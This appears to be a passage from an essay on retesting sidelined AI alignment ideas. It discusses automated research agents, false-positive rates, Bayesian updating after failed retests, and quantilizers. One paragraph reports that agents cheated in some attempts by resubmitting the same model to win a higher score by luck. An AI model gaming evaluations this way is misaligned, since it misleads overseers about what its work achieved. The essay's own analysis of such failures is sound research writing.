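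AI systems that do research could make *C* much smaller. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes and used the scores to choose what to try next. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers. At that rate, 40 hours would cost $160, and the idea would need only a 0.16 per cent chance of working. (This leaves out the graphics processors and the people who check the results.)

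The agents' methods reduced all ten problems, including on tests the agents hadn't seen. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best methods beat the best human idea after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, since the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

Chen and colleagues also had agents start from a human idea, and their instructions would suit a retest of a sidelined proposal. The agent had to implement the idea faithfully, compare it with the untrained model and then try to improve it, and could abandon the idea only after giving it a fair try. A retest would probably need such instructions, because agents left to themselves mostly followed the popular literature. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods were variations on one approach.

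Cheap tests also produce more false successes. Suppose researchers retest 1,000 sidelined ideas, of which 20 work. If the test passes 80 per cent of working ideas and 5 per cent of the others, 16 working ideas pass, and so do 49 that don't work. Only about a quarter of the apparent successes are real. Testing those 65 ideas again, independently, raises the share to about 84 per cent, so some of the savings should go towards repeating successful tests.

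Automated research is a kind of best-of-*n* sampling. Chen and colleagues point out that each of their best results is the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so it is probably too high. They also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by luck. They therefore checked the best methods on tests they had not used for selection.

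The case for retesting gets stronger mainly for ideas that a short experiment can measure, such as penalties for side effects, steering methods and best-of-*n* on single answers. It gets much less of a boost for eliciting latent knowledge, because people can't tell whether the answers are right, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to such problems. The 50-step test of quantilizers falls in between, because failures that take days to appear won't show up in 30-minute trials.

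### Can "conditions have changed" excuse any failure?

A sceptic could object that this gives the supporters of a failed idea a permanent excuse. AI improves every year, so they can always say that conditions have changed and ask for another try.

Advocates of a sidelined idea can say that conditions have changed, but they have to name one condition that explains the original failure and show that it has changed, by measuring it separately from whether the idea now works. "Models are better" fails this test for the probe that looked for consistent answers, because its objective would have the same flaw in a better model. For quantilizers, the claim that we can now sample human-like actions in most situations does pass, but only for the part of the failure caused by the lack of a base distribution.

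Supporters also have to accept a failed retest as evidence against their view. Suppose we think at first that an idea's failure is as likely to be contingent as principled. Suppose also that a retest under the new conditions has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding if the failure was contingent, and a 10 per cent chance if it was principled. After one failed retest, the probability that the original failure was contingent drops from 50 to 18 per cent, and after a second independent one it drops to about 5 per cent. Supporters can still propose a different missing condition, but they should have to explain why they didn't name it before the first retest.

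Conditions can also change for the worse. Quantilizers need a model that behaves roughly like a trusted person, and language models come closest to that when they have only learned to imitate human text. Developers now train them heavily with reinforcement learning, often on long tasks, which rewards them for finding approaches a person wouldn't have tried. The newest models may therefore make a worse base distribution than older ones, despite being much better at the work.
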